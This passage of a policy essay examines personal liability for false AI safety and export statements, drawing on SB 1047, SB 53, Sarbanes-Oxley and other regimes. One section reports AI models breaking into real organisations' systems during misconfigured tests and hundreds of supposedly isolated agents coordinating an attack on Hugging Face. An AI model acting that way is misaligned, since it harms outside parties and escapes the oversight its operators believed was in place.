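Suppose exporters make 1,000 shipments and 50 of them, or 5%, go to the wrong place. Officials visit the buyers in the 100 most suspicious cases, which include 30 of the 50 diversions. If the visits expose all of those diversions, 30% of the checks fail, six times the true rate. If buyers hide half of them by putting on a convincing display, 15% fail, and a reader who saw only that figure could not work out that the true rate was 5%.

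Officials could estimate the true rate of diversion by choosing some checks at random. If 5 of 100 random checks found a diversion, the true rate of detectable diversion would probably be between 2% and 11%. That range is wide, and it excludes diversions that a visit cannot detect. Random checks would also take up inspectors' time with buyers who look honest, so a department under pressure to produce seizures has little reason to make them.

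### Why copied weights are harder to follow

The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly shipped servers to China and needed replicas in the warehouse to show inspectors. Someone who copies model weights needs no replica, because the original file stays where the recipient declared it.

Copying is also fast. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and it crosses a border without a physical shipment, a freight forwarder or a customs form. The repealed AI diffusion rule would have required approved data centres to limit their connection speeds. At one megabit a second, the same transfer takes about 93 days, which gives a monitoring system time to detect it. But a network limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk.

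Stolen or diverted hardware also still depends on its maker to some extent. Nvidia told the Associated Press that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, which makes them less useful over time. A copied model needs no spare parts, but it does need chips to run on, so officials who track large groups of chips may find indirect evidence of an unauthorised copy. They would still have to show which model was running.

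Criminal cases about weights may therefore remain rare whether or not false statements about them are rare.

### Developers' promises to the White House

Most of the evidence on safety statements comes from outsiders who compare a company's promises with what it publishes. The widest comparison, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scores 16 companies on the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights.

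The average company scored just over half of the available points, and OpenAI came first with 83%. Companies did worst on the security of their weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues scored what companies had disclosed in public, so the 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a company's security could help a thief. A low score means that an outsider often could not tell whether a company had kept its word, not that the company lied.

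### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework also breaks the law. An early dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, a level that triggers extra safeguards under its framework.

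The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had skipped one set of those safeguards. The group read the framework as requiring OpenAI to protect against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving the people in charge of it, before releasing any model at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the requirement to apply only when a model with strong cyber skills could also work on its own for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

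The two sides mostly agree about what OpenAI did but disagree about what its framework required. If the watchdog's reading is correct, OpenAI broke its framework, and a statement that it had followed the framework was false. SB 53 would still excuse the statement if it was reasonable and OpenAI made it in good faith. Records from before the release could help show whether OpenAI acted in good faith. The company has a good argument that it was sincere if its staff already understood the rule in the narrower way, but a much weaker one if its lawyers found that reading after the complaint.

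The narrower reading also depends on a judgement that the model cannot work alone for long periods. OpenAI inferred this from tests that measured the ability indirectly, so a court that accepted OpenAI's reading would still have to ask whether those tests were good enough.

A company that writes its own framework can also benefit from its vague wording, so this rule shouldn't rely on good faith alone. The watchdog's complaint doesn't settle the matter, because only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty.

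### Test environments that were not sealed

Developers also make statements about the conditions of their tests, for instance that a test ran in an environment with no connection to real systems. Disclosures in summer 2026 showed that such a statement can be false even when the people running the test believe it.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Also in July, a cybersecurity test led to an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting website Hugging Face. An investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

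Suppose the invented officer had signed this sentence in May: "We ran all cybersecurity tests in a sealed environment." If one of her team's tests had a fault like Anthropic's, the sentence would have been false, but she would not have committed perjury or violated section 1001 if she and her engineers believed it. Whether she was careless would depend on how her team had tested the seal. An engineer who tried to reach the internet from inside the environment and read the records of outgoing traffic would have a far better excuse than one who relied on the settings page.

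She could have signed a narrower claim: "We blocked outgoing connections, tried to get past the block in these ten ways, and found no outside traffic in our records up to 30 April." That claim would still be true if the team had overlooked a connection, and a regulator could see how hard they had looked. After the summer's disclosures, it also became harder to sign the broader claim that an environment is sealed in good faith, and an officer who does so now without asking for any test is close to reckless.

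### Lies, careless errors and honest errors

The cases fall into three groups, with some doubt about which group several of them belong to.

| Statement | Kind of error | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu's shipping papers | Lie | His guilty plea, and his written acknowledgement of the rule |
| False end-use records in the Super Micro case | Lie by Sun; alleged lie by Liaw and Chang | Sun's guilty plea; Liaw denies the charges, and Chang is a fugitive |
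| Huang's account of her role at Megaspeed | Lie, according to the police | A police warning, without a trial |
| Super Micro's 2024 finding of "no evidence" | Honest or careless, if it was an error at all | The review covered 11 transactions |
| OpenAI's claim to have complied with SB 53 | Disputed | The meaning of its framework, and what its staff believed before the release |
| A claim that a faulty test environment was sealed | Honest or careless | Whether anybody had tested the seal |

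The hardware cases mostly involve lies or alleged lies, while the doubtful cases are mostly about reviews and safety. This doesn't show that chip exporters are less honest than AI developers. Prosecutors bring criminal cases mainly over lies, while a careless exporter is more likely to receive a civil penalty or a private warning. Outsiders can rarely see the records that would show whether a false safety claim was a lie or a mistake, so even a lie may look like a disagreement over wording.

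## How personal liability is meant to work and where it can fail

Under most AI laws, the company pays any penalty for a false safety statement. Personal liability adds a fine, a ban or a prison term for the individual who made the statement. This threat is meant to make an officer read the test logs before she signs, and refuse to sign if they don't support the claim.

### Why a company fine may not be enough

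A fine on a company can be tiny compared with its revenue. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a developer with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in about every eight minutes. A $100 million fine would equal less than 14 hours of that developer's revenue.

The fine also falls on the shareholders, most of whom had nothing to do with the statement. If an executive who owns 1% of the company approves a lie and the company pays $100 million, she loses $1 million, and a colleague with no shares may lose nothing.

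A small or failing company has the opposite problem, because it can't pay a large fine. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls a party "judgment proof" if it cannot fully pay what it legally owes. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets could spend $10 million on tests that would cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 6% to 1%. The tests are worth $50 million to the public (5% of $1 billion) but only $2.5 million to the start-up (5% of the $50 million it could lose), so it skips them. As Shavell (2005) explains, such parties also take part in risky activities too often. One solution is to require anyone carrying on the activity to have a minimum level of assets or liability insurance.

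A law textbook on Open Casebook points out that the threat of prison can deter people when their limited wealth makes fines ineffective, but that a corporation can only pay. But prison is expensive for society, which has to run it and loses the prisoner's work. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) therefore treat it as a second-best option for cases where an individual has too little money or the law sets fines too low.

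A company that expects to pay for its employees' misconduct has a reason to discipline them. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, ask whether the state should also punish employees when the company is already liable. One argument for doing so is that an employer can fire an employee or sue her for what she owns, but can't imprison her. The employer may also not want to punish an officer who signed a false attestation. If the lie brought the company $100 million and cost it $1 million, the company is more likely to reward the officer than to punish her.

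Punishing only individuals would be a mistake, though. Coffee (2022) agrees that the threat of punishment can deter executives, but argues that the most senior ones are much harder to identify and prosecute than their companies. A company that also faces criminal liability has a stronger reason to monitor its staff, report violations and turn in those responsible. Prosecutors often need that help to build a case against an individual.

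### The signatory's calculation

The deterrence condition for a company can be rewritten for the person who signs. Let h be her private gain from a lie, such as a bonus or a rise in the value of her shares. Let L be her personal penalty, including whatever she would pay to stay out of prison. The chance that somebody discovers the falsehood is p, and r is the chance that prosecutors can then prove her guilt. Suppose that she loses the gain if anyone discovers the falsehood. The lie is deterred when

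prL > (1 − p)h.

With h at $20 million, L at $50 million and p at 0.5, lying has an expected gain of $10 million. The expected penalty is $5 million if r is 0.2, which leaves lying profitable, but rises to $12.5 million if r is 0.5, which makes lying a losing bet. The break-even point is r = 0.4.

| | h | p | r | Expected penalty | Expected gain | Does the lie pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
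| Founder, guilt hard to prove | $20 million | 0.5 | 0.2 | $5 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Founder, guilt easier to prove | $20 million | 0.5 | 0.5 | $12.5 million | $10 million | No |
| Employee, guilt hard to prove | $1 million | 0.5 | 0.2 | $5 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Founder, falsehood hard to discover | $20 million | 0.1 | 1 | $5 million | $18 million | Yes |

The main theoretical advantage of personal liability is that an employee who signs a false statement would bear the whole penalty but receive only a small part of the gain. If a lie is worth $100 million to the company, a founder with 20% of the shares would gain $20 million, while an employee with 1% would gain $1 million, so the same penalty deters the employee far more easily. This advantage shrinks if the company offers her a large bonus for an early release or threatens to fire her if she won't sign.

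Personal liability does little to keep claims true when nobody can check them. If the chance of discovery is 10%, a founder expects to profit from lying even if every discovered lie leads to a conviction. The penalty would have to exceed $180 million to deter him, so a fine won't work if he owns less than that. As in the inspection game, a heavier penalty might also lead the regulator to check less often, which would lower the chance of discovery.

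If the signatory keeps her gain unless a court convicts her, her expected gain at r = 0.5 is $15 million, and lying is profitable again. A company could avoid this with a contract that requires her to return the bonus if the claim behind it proves false, whether or not she knew. She would then lose only money she shouldn't have received.

### Officers who avoid finding out

A law that punishes only knowing lies gives an officer a reason to avoid learning the facts. Suppose r is 0.5 if she reads the logs and lies about them, but 0.1 if she never opens them. Staying ignorant reduces her expected penalty from $12.5 million to $2.5 million. If Congress doubled L to $100 million, ignorance would save her $20 million instead of $10 million, so a harsher penalty can strengthen her incentive not to look.

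Courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the prosecutor still has to show that the officer suspected something. An officer who arranges from the start never to receive bad news leaves little evidence of suspicion. Whole organisations can avoid bad news in this way. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted even though the operators followed formal procedures.

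The usual answer is a duty of inquiry, which requires the officer to investigate before she signs. A late version of California's *SB 1047*, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed, included such a duty. It would have required the signing officer to describe how she had verified that the company complied, which materials she had reviewed and what tests supported the statement, and to give contact details for any outsiders she had relied on.

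These details are much easier to check than the safety claim itself. If she writes that she read the logs of all twelve tests on 3 May, the company's access records can show that she opened only four. That gives a prosecutor evidence of a plain lie, and r goes up. But an officer can open a log without understanding it, and a company can turn the review into a routine of scrolling through 4,000 pages in an afternoon. A better form would ask her specifically about tests that failed, crashed or ended early.

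### Blame that moves down the company

An officer can't check a frontier model alone, so she will ask team leaders to sign internal statements about their own work. These sign-offs can make the final attestation more accurate, because the people signing know the facts firsthand. They also create records, so if the head of testing wrote that the twelfth test had crashed, the officer can't easily claim later that nobody told her.

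The same paperwork can protect the officer by shifting blame to her staff. She can say she relied on five signed statements, and the blame then falls on an engineer who had no power to delay the release. Warnings also get lost on the way up. If a warning passes through five managers and each has a 90% chance of passing it on clearly, it reaches the officer clearly only 59% of the time. She may then sign a false statement in good faith.

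A law can limit this by specifying who must sign. SB 1047 required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign. That person can order more tests or stop a release, and the signature identifies whom to investigate, although it doesn't prove what that person knew. If the law requires only "a responsible officer", a company could appoint someone with an impressive title and no authority while the founder makes the decisions.

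Most developers have not publicly put a dedicated executive in charge of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, one of which was having such an executive. The median score on that criterion was 0%. Only Anthropic described a similar position in detail, for which it received 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each received 25% for mentioning a related role.

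The scores measure what companies wrote, so some may have a risk officer whom their frameworks don't mention. But Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who could make the final decision on steps such as pausing development, or veto them. An outsider who wanted to hold someone responsible for a false claim about following the framework would often have no named person to start with.

### Indemnity and insurance

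Companies often promise to repay their managers' legal costs and fines (an indemnity), and they also buy insurance for their managers. Suppose the officer's $50 million penalty, L, consists of $30 million in fines and legal bills and a prison term that she would pay $20 million to avoid. If the company covers the $30 million, L falls to $20 million. With p and r both at 0.5, her expected penalty is then $5 million, half of her expected gain from the lie. A company that made $100 million from the lie would readily cover the $30 million.

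The law could let a company fund an officer's defence but require her to repay the money if a court finds that she knowingly lied, and forbid the company to pay her fine. Banning all indemnities would go too far, because the cost of a defence could ruin an innocent officer. Insurance policies for executives usually exclude proven fraud already, but if she settles without admitting anything, nobody has proved fraud, and the insurer or the company may end up paying. The limits should therefore apply to penalties in settlements too.

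Even with these limits, a company can raise the signer's salary in advance to compensate for the risk. But it can't serve her prison sentence, which is a practical reason to keep prison available as a penalty for deliberate lies.

Insurance is more useful for the company's own liability. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident can charge a careless developer more, or refuse cover until the developer improves its tests. Insuring deliberate lies would only reduce the financial penalty for lying.

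### Vague claims and overcautious officers

Vague wording helps liars, but it can also frighten honest officers, who don't know how a prosecutor will read it. Safety frameworks contain plenty of it. Stelling and colleagues found risk thresholds that depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", and commitments that companies would carry out "as appropriate".

An officer who swears that her company "followed" its safety framework is partly swearing to an interpretation of it, even if the company has good intentions. In a July 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) said that its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months writing its framework and still discovered many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

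A regulator can reduce this risk by prescribing a narrow factual text, like the statement about 200 attempts without safety filters. The officer can put her judgements about the remaining danger in a separate section, with her reasons. The regulator would have to revise the prescribed text regularly, because a question about this year's tests may not cover the main danger in next year's model.

Honest officers may worry about punishment even when the text is clear. If an honest signature carries a 1% chance of a wrongful $50 million penalty, each signature has an expected cost to the officer of $500,000. Someone who signs four times a year would want an extra $2 million a year, or would refuse the job. The company might then fill the post with whoever worries least about signing, which is the opposite of the law's purpose.

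Other officers would sign but list every danger they could imagine. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted that lawyers would advise start-ups to do this under SB 1047, and that the lists would become less informative as a result. It cited a study of financial reports in which more disclosure, beyond a certain point, was associated with worse decisions by analysts.

A good-faith defence can reassure honest officers. The June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) let a developer avoid many of the bill's duties by certifying, before training, why its model would qualify for an exemption. A developer that got this wrong in good faith remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training. It also had to stop operating the model until it met the ordinary rules.

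Such a defence also helps liars, who will claim that they acted in good faith. Requiring evidence from before the signature would limit this abuse. An honest officer can easily produce her notes and her questions to the testing team, while a liar would have to forge them.

### When liability discourages internal investigations

The law professor Jennifer Arlen has argued that liability can backfire by discouraging a company from investigating itself. An investigation may stop misconduct, but it also produces interview notes and emails that the government can use against the company. Hamdani and Klement similarly conclude that harsh penalties on an entire professional firm, such as an accounting firm, might discourage monitoring.

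Suppose a developer suspects that an old safety report is false. If it does nothing, there is a 10% chance that the government finds out and fines it $100 million, an expected cost of $10 million. If it investigates and the evidence raises that chance to 60%, the expected cost is $60 million. A company that cares only about the fine therefore doesn't investigate, and the same people write the next report.

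*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) therefore separates the question of how to design the company's liability from the question of how to divide liability between the company and its employees. One option is a lower fine for companies that investigate and report themselves. In this example, the company would gain by reporting only if the reduced fine were below $10 million, but that 90% discount would make the original lie much less risky. If the chance of outside discovery were 40%, any fine below $40 million would be low enough. Leniency thus works better when outsiders are also likely to find the lie. Coffee would grant leniency only for concrete conduct that improves deterrence, which could include giving prosecutors the evidence against an executive.

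Personal liability creates a conflict of interest. The officer who signed the old report may be the person who decides whether to investigate it, and she could go to prison if the investigation finds that it was false. Independent directors should make that decision instead.

### How SB 1047 lost its perjury clause

California came close to making AI executives personally liable for false safety certifications. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The official summary of one early version describes an annual certification of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, but doesn't mention perjury. By April, the summary of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) included the words "under penalty of perjury". The June version kept them and extended the penalty to certifications for an exemption.

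Opponents attacked the clause all summer. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes a letter from start-ups, organised by the investment firm Y Combinator, claiming that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". That was wrong because, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains, perjury in California requires a knowing lie, much as the federal offence does. Wiener replied that honest mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model would not be perjury.

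Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful argument. It accepted that perjury requires wilfulness, but objected that officers had to certify the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms a model might reasonably cause, and the risk that the developer's safety protocol would not prevent them. The firm feared that an officer could be charged for leaving out a terrible but unlikely outcome. An officer who honestly thought the outcome too unlikely to mention would not be guilty, but might still have to convince an investigator of that. Brookings notes that some critics also worried about an ambitious prosecutor.

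In its July letter, Anthropic asked legislators to remove criminal penalties and terms like "perjury" because the bill could achieve its main aims without them. It still wanted the state to be able to act against materially false statements about a safety protocol before any harm occurred, and it wanted protection for employees who reported such statements.

Wiener removed the penalty of perjury from SB 1047 on 15 August 2024, in amendments that some observers thought weakened the bill but improved its chances, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The certifications became "statements of compliance", which a senior officer still had to sign. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, said that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would apply to these statements.

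The opponents had a fair point about the risk assessment, which required judgement, but a much weaker case against swearing to facts, such as which materials the officer had read. Wiener could have kept the penalty of perjury for those facts and dropped it for the assessment, but the amendment removed it from both.

Brookings suggests the change might not have mattered much, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convictions are even rarer. In terms of the formula, r was already so low that a smaller L would make little difference. Brookings adds that the penalty of perjury more often serves to stress the need for truthful testimony.

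Another amendment, which may have mattered more, let the state seek a civil penalty from a developer only if a violation caused harm or created an imminent risk to public safety. Suppose an officer signed a false statement about twelve tests, and an employee exposed it before anyone was hurt. Unless the model posed an imminent risk, the developer would owe no civil penalty under the bill, although the attorney general could still seek a court order. The amendment was weaker than Anthropic's proposal on the one point where the company had wanted early enforcement.

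Anthropic nevertheless decided that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that nothing then prevented companies from making misleading statements about their safety protocols or test results, and counted the bill's honesty requirements among its main benefits. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

He then convened a group of AI experts to advise on a new approach. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* presents SB 53, which the legislature passed a year later, as the result of their recommendations. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill and said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047. Under the amended SB 1047, fines for false statements depended on harm or an imminent risk. SB 53 removed that condition, but it also removed the requirement for a senior officer's signature, so the state would have to work out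 for itself who at the company knew that the statement was false.

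## Evidence on whether personal liability makes statements more truthful

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the best-studied law that makes executives personally responsible for their companies' statements. Congress passed it in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of every company that files reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, to certify those reports.

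### What the officers certify

Section 302 of the act applies to every quarterly and annual report. The two officers certify that they have read the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They also certify that they have set up a system that brings important information to them, checked whether it works, and told the auditors about any fraud by managers and any serious weaknesses in the system. The SEC can bring a civil case against an officer over a false certificate.

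Section 906 adds a shorter certificate with criminal penalties. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the law's requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If she acts wilfully, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years. Wilfulness usually means knowing that the conduct is unlawful, so the lower penalty would apply to an officer who knew the figures were wrong but did not know that signing them was a crime, which is presumably rare among the heads of listed companies.

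Under Section 304, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, both officers must return any bonuses they received and any profits they made from selling company shares in the year after the faulty report. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that they owe the money even if someone else committed the misconduct.

### How investors reacted to the first certificates

On 27 June 2002, a month before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC ordered the heads of the largest American companies to swear to their recent reports or explain in writing why they could not. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied 688 firms with a deadline of 14 August. A sworn signature did not raise a company's share price, and a missing one did not lower it, though both should have happened if investors had doubted some of the accounts. Haslem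 told Florida State University (2007) that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

Chang and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, tested the same order and found the opposite. Shares in firms whose chiefs certified rose more, on average, than the market's movement would predict. Shares in the 42 bank holding companies under the order also rose, by an average of 0.3% to 0.6% on the day the companies certified. These gains tended to be larger at banks that were hard for outsiders to judge, for example because of risky lending. Investors may therefore learn more from a signature when they have few other ways to check a claim, as with most claims about AI safety.

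However, share prices show whether investors learned something from a certificate, and a false certificate can also reassure them. Richard Scrushy, founder and chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, swore to its accounts on the day of the deadline. Prosecutors later put the fraud in HealthSouth's accounts at about $2.7 billion.

### Earnings management before and after 2002

Other researchers have studied the accounts themselves, mostly looking for earnings management, the use of legal or illegal methods to reach a profit target. Suppose a company needs a profit of $100 million and is heading for $97 million. It can raise its estimate of how many customers will pay their bills, adding $3 million to its reported profit, which is called accrual-based management. Or it can cancel $3 million of research, which is called real management. Cancelling the research may damage the company,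 but the profit figure is correct and the chief executive can certify it truthfully.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, measured both kinds of earnings management using 87,217 yearly observations of 8,157 American non-financial firms from 1987 to 2005. They compared the gap between each firm's reported profit and its cash from operations with the gap they would expect given its industry, size, sales growth and equipment. They treated the unexplained difference as a sign of manipulation. This measure is rough because an honest but unusual business also produces an unexplained difference.

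Accrual-based earnings management rose until 2002 and then fell significantly, while real earnings management fell before the act and rose after it. The same change appeared among the firms with the most obvious motive, such as those that barely avoided a loss or beat analysts' forecasts by a cent a share or less. Cohen and colleagues suggest that companies switched methods because auditors and regulators are less likely to question a decision about production or prices than an accounting estimate. They also cite a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in which 80% of managers said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target.

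Personal liability for AI safety reports could produce a similar switch. An officer who faces prison for reporting false test results can avoid that risk by ordering weaker tests and reporting the results accurately. The reports would become more truthful, but the models would be no safer unless the law also set a minimum standard for the tests.

The strength of the accounting evidence for this prediction is less certain. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, repeated the original analysis with different samples, models and definitions, and extended it past 2005. Their results supported many of the original conclusions, but the time trends depended on some research choices, and the trade-off between the two methods was weaker after the act. They had "mixed success" in reproducing the original figures.

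### Why the effect of the signature is hard to isolate

Suppose a company exaggerated its profits in 2001 and stopped in 2003. By then its chief executive was signing certificates, but its auditor also answered to a new federal oversight board and could no longer sell the company most kinds of consulting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had given employees who reported fraud more protection. The chief executive had also seen police lead executives of other companies away in handcuffs. Any of these, including the certificates, could explain why the company stopped, and they all affected thousands of companies at about the same time.

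For this reason, Cohen and colleagues do not credit the act alone. They also found evidence for pay as a rival explanation for the scandals. Stock options grew to as much as 45% of executives' total pay in 2001, and once they accounted for pay, accrual-based earnings management in 2000 and 2001 was no longer unusually high. The link between options and inflated profits weakened after 2002. One possible reason they mention is that executives could have to return bonuses, which would fit the theory that liability works better when signatories cannot keep what they gained.

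Comparing companies that chose to certify with companies that did not has a different weakness, which is that honest officers have less to fear from signing. Vermeer, in *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014), found that firms whose officers certified their accounts voluntarily were less likely to push reported profits upwards, but the certificates may have revealed the officers' honesty without causing it. A compulsory certificate reveals much less about honesty because everybody has to sign. It can make statements more truthful only by changing what officers do when they would not have signed voluntarily.

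India offers a somewhat better test because its Companies Act of 2013 required certification of annual accounts but not quarterly results, so the same companies published both certified and uncertified figures. A manager whose company earned 198 million rupees may be tempted to report 200 million. If many managers do this, the second digit of reported profits is too often a zero and too rarely a nine. Annual profits showed this pattern before the act but not after it, while quarterly profits showed no improvement, as one would expect if certification worked. Stricter auditing could also explain the difference, because auditors examine annual accounts more closely than quarterly ones and the same act tightened the rules on auditors.

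So certification may well have contributed to more careful accounts, but nobody has measured its contribution separately from that of the auditors.

### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Scrushy was the first chief executive charged with false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley, and the prosecutors' evidence looked strong. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him, and one had secretly recorded conversations with him. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had run the fraud without telling him and were blaming him to shorten their sentences. In June 2005 an Alabama jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

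Both sides at Scrushy's criminal trial accepted that somebody had falsified the accounts he certified, so the verdict depended on whether the jurors were sure that he knew. Four years later, in a civil case brought by shareholders, a judge needed only to find it more likely than not that he knew. The judge concluded that Scrushy had known of the fraud and taken part in it, and ordered him to pay $2.9 billion, one of the largest civil judgments ever against an executive. The criminal case had led to no punishment, although it concerned the same signature and much the same facts.

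The certificate had more effect on one of his subordinates. Weston Smith, a finance chief at HealthSouth, testified that he had wanted to resign in August 2002 rather than sign accounts he knew were false, but that his colleagues persuaded him to sign. He went to the authorities the following March, pleaded guilty to false certification among other charges, and received a 27-month prison sentence. As the signatory's calculation would predict, the new penalty frightened a man who stood to gain less than the founder, but not soon enough to stop him from signing a false certificate in August.

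### Regimes in New York, Britain and American food and drug law

If knowledge is so hard to prove, a law can require less of it. Three existing systems do so in different ways.

| | Who can face a penalty | Fault required | Known penalties on individuals | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's cybersecurity certificate | In practice, the company | None, for a breach of the rule | None publicly known | None known |
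| Britain's Senior Managers Regime | The manager in charge of the area | Failure to take reasonable steps | A handful of fines | Regulator's survey of firms |
| US responsible-officer doctrine | An officer with the power to prevent the violation | None | Fines, probation and a few short prison terms | None known |

Banks, insurers and other businesses licensed by New York's Department of Financial Services have had to certify since 2018 that they comply with its cybersecurity rule. At first they could only certify compliance, so a company with a known gap had to file a false certificate or none. Since April 2024 such a company can instead file an acknowledgement that lists the parts of the rule it has not met and when it expects to meet them. The highest-ranking executive and the head of information security both sign, and the company must keep the supporting records for five years.

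The department has fined several companies partly over improper certificates, including National Securities ($3 million in 2021), Carnival ($5 million in 2022) and EyeMed ($4.5 million in 2022). Hackers had already broken into all three, which drew the department's attention, so the fines don't show how many companies without a known breach also filed false certificates. The department's new office for frontier AI may well use this form as a model. The option to admit a gap would be worth copying, because it gives an honest officer a true statement to sign and removes the excuse that everyone had to sign the same sentence.

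Britain's Senior Managers Regime began in 2016 for banks and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so the regulator knows whom to ask when something goes wrong. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban her for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that their steps were reasonable, but dropped the idea before the regime took full effect and left the burden of proof with the regulator.

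Penalties have been rare. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, about £82,000. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not access their accounts. Abarca had not made sure that the bank got enough assurance that its supplier was ready to run the system. Regulators did not have to prove that he lied or even suspected a problem. An AI officer who relied on a data centre's assurance about its security could be liable in the same way.

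Staley was later penalized personally for a misleading statement by Barclays. In 2019 he approved a letter in which the bank told the regulator that he had not had a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The regulator found the letter misleading after it obtained old emails between the two men, and in 2025 a tribunal upheld his ban from senior financial posts and set the fine at £1.1 million. The emails were held by a different bank, and without them the letter might not have been found misleading.

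In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This figure deserves some caution because the firms were telling their own regulator that its rules worked. The survey also did not measure whether the firms' statements had become more accurate.

**Responsible officers.** Under American food and drug law, a company officer can be guilty of a crime for a violation she didn't know about. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors twice found rats in a warehouse of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. The chain's president had delegated the cleaning to people he trusted, but the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent the violation and had not done so. He was fined $250. An officer can avoid conviction by showing that she was powerless to prevent the violation.

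The doctrine also covers statements, because a false or misleading label is an offence. In 2007 three executives of the maker of the painkiller OxyContin pleaded guilty after the company described the drug as less addictive than it was. They did not admit knowing about the false claims, but they paid a combined $34.5 million and received three years' probation. Prison is unusual, though two egg producers were sentenced to three months each over a salmonella outbreak in 2010.

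Under such a rule, an AI officer would have no reason to avoid the test logs, since ignorance would not excuse her. But the penalty would also fall on careful people, and prosecutors seem reluctant to use it often. A modest fine that requires no proof of fault, with prison reserved for proven lies, would keep most of the benefit. The fine would suit the claim that the files match, which she can check in minutes, much better than the claim that a model is harmless.

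### Whether signing itself makes people honest

Signing a statement may remind people to be honest, whatever the penalty. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people lied less when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. In one laboratory experiment, 37% of those who signed first exaggerated their score on a puzzle task for money, against 79% of those who signed last. The paper also described a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer, in which those who signed first reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed last. Reporting more miles would have raised their premiums. Several government bodies moved the signature line on their forms.

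In 2020 the original researchers and two others published five similar experiments with 4,559 people and a direct repetition with 1,235, and signing first made no difference in any of them. The researchers also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had started with very different mileages, which should not happen if a computer assigns people at random.

Researchers at the blog Data Colada then showed in August 2021 that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. The distances real drivers travel cluster around a typical value, but in this file every distance up to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and no car was driven farther than that. The journal retracted the paper the next month.

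These experiments compared two places for a signature. They did not test whether signing under threat of prison makes people more truthful than not signing at all. A trial in Guatemala came closer to testing that. Kettle and colleagues (2017) showed 627,242 taxpayers one of several messages just before they filed a return online. One asked for a declaration of honesty, and another described the penalties for lying. None of the messages changed the average amount of tax people declared. A message on a screen is a weak treatment, and executives have lawyers who explain the penalties to them at length. Still, the wording above the signature line probably matters mainly because of what it lets a prosecutor prove later.

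### Certainty and severity of punishment

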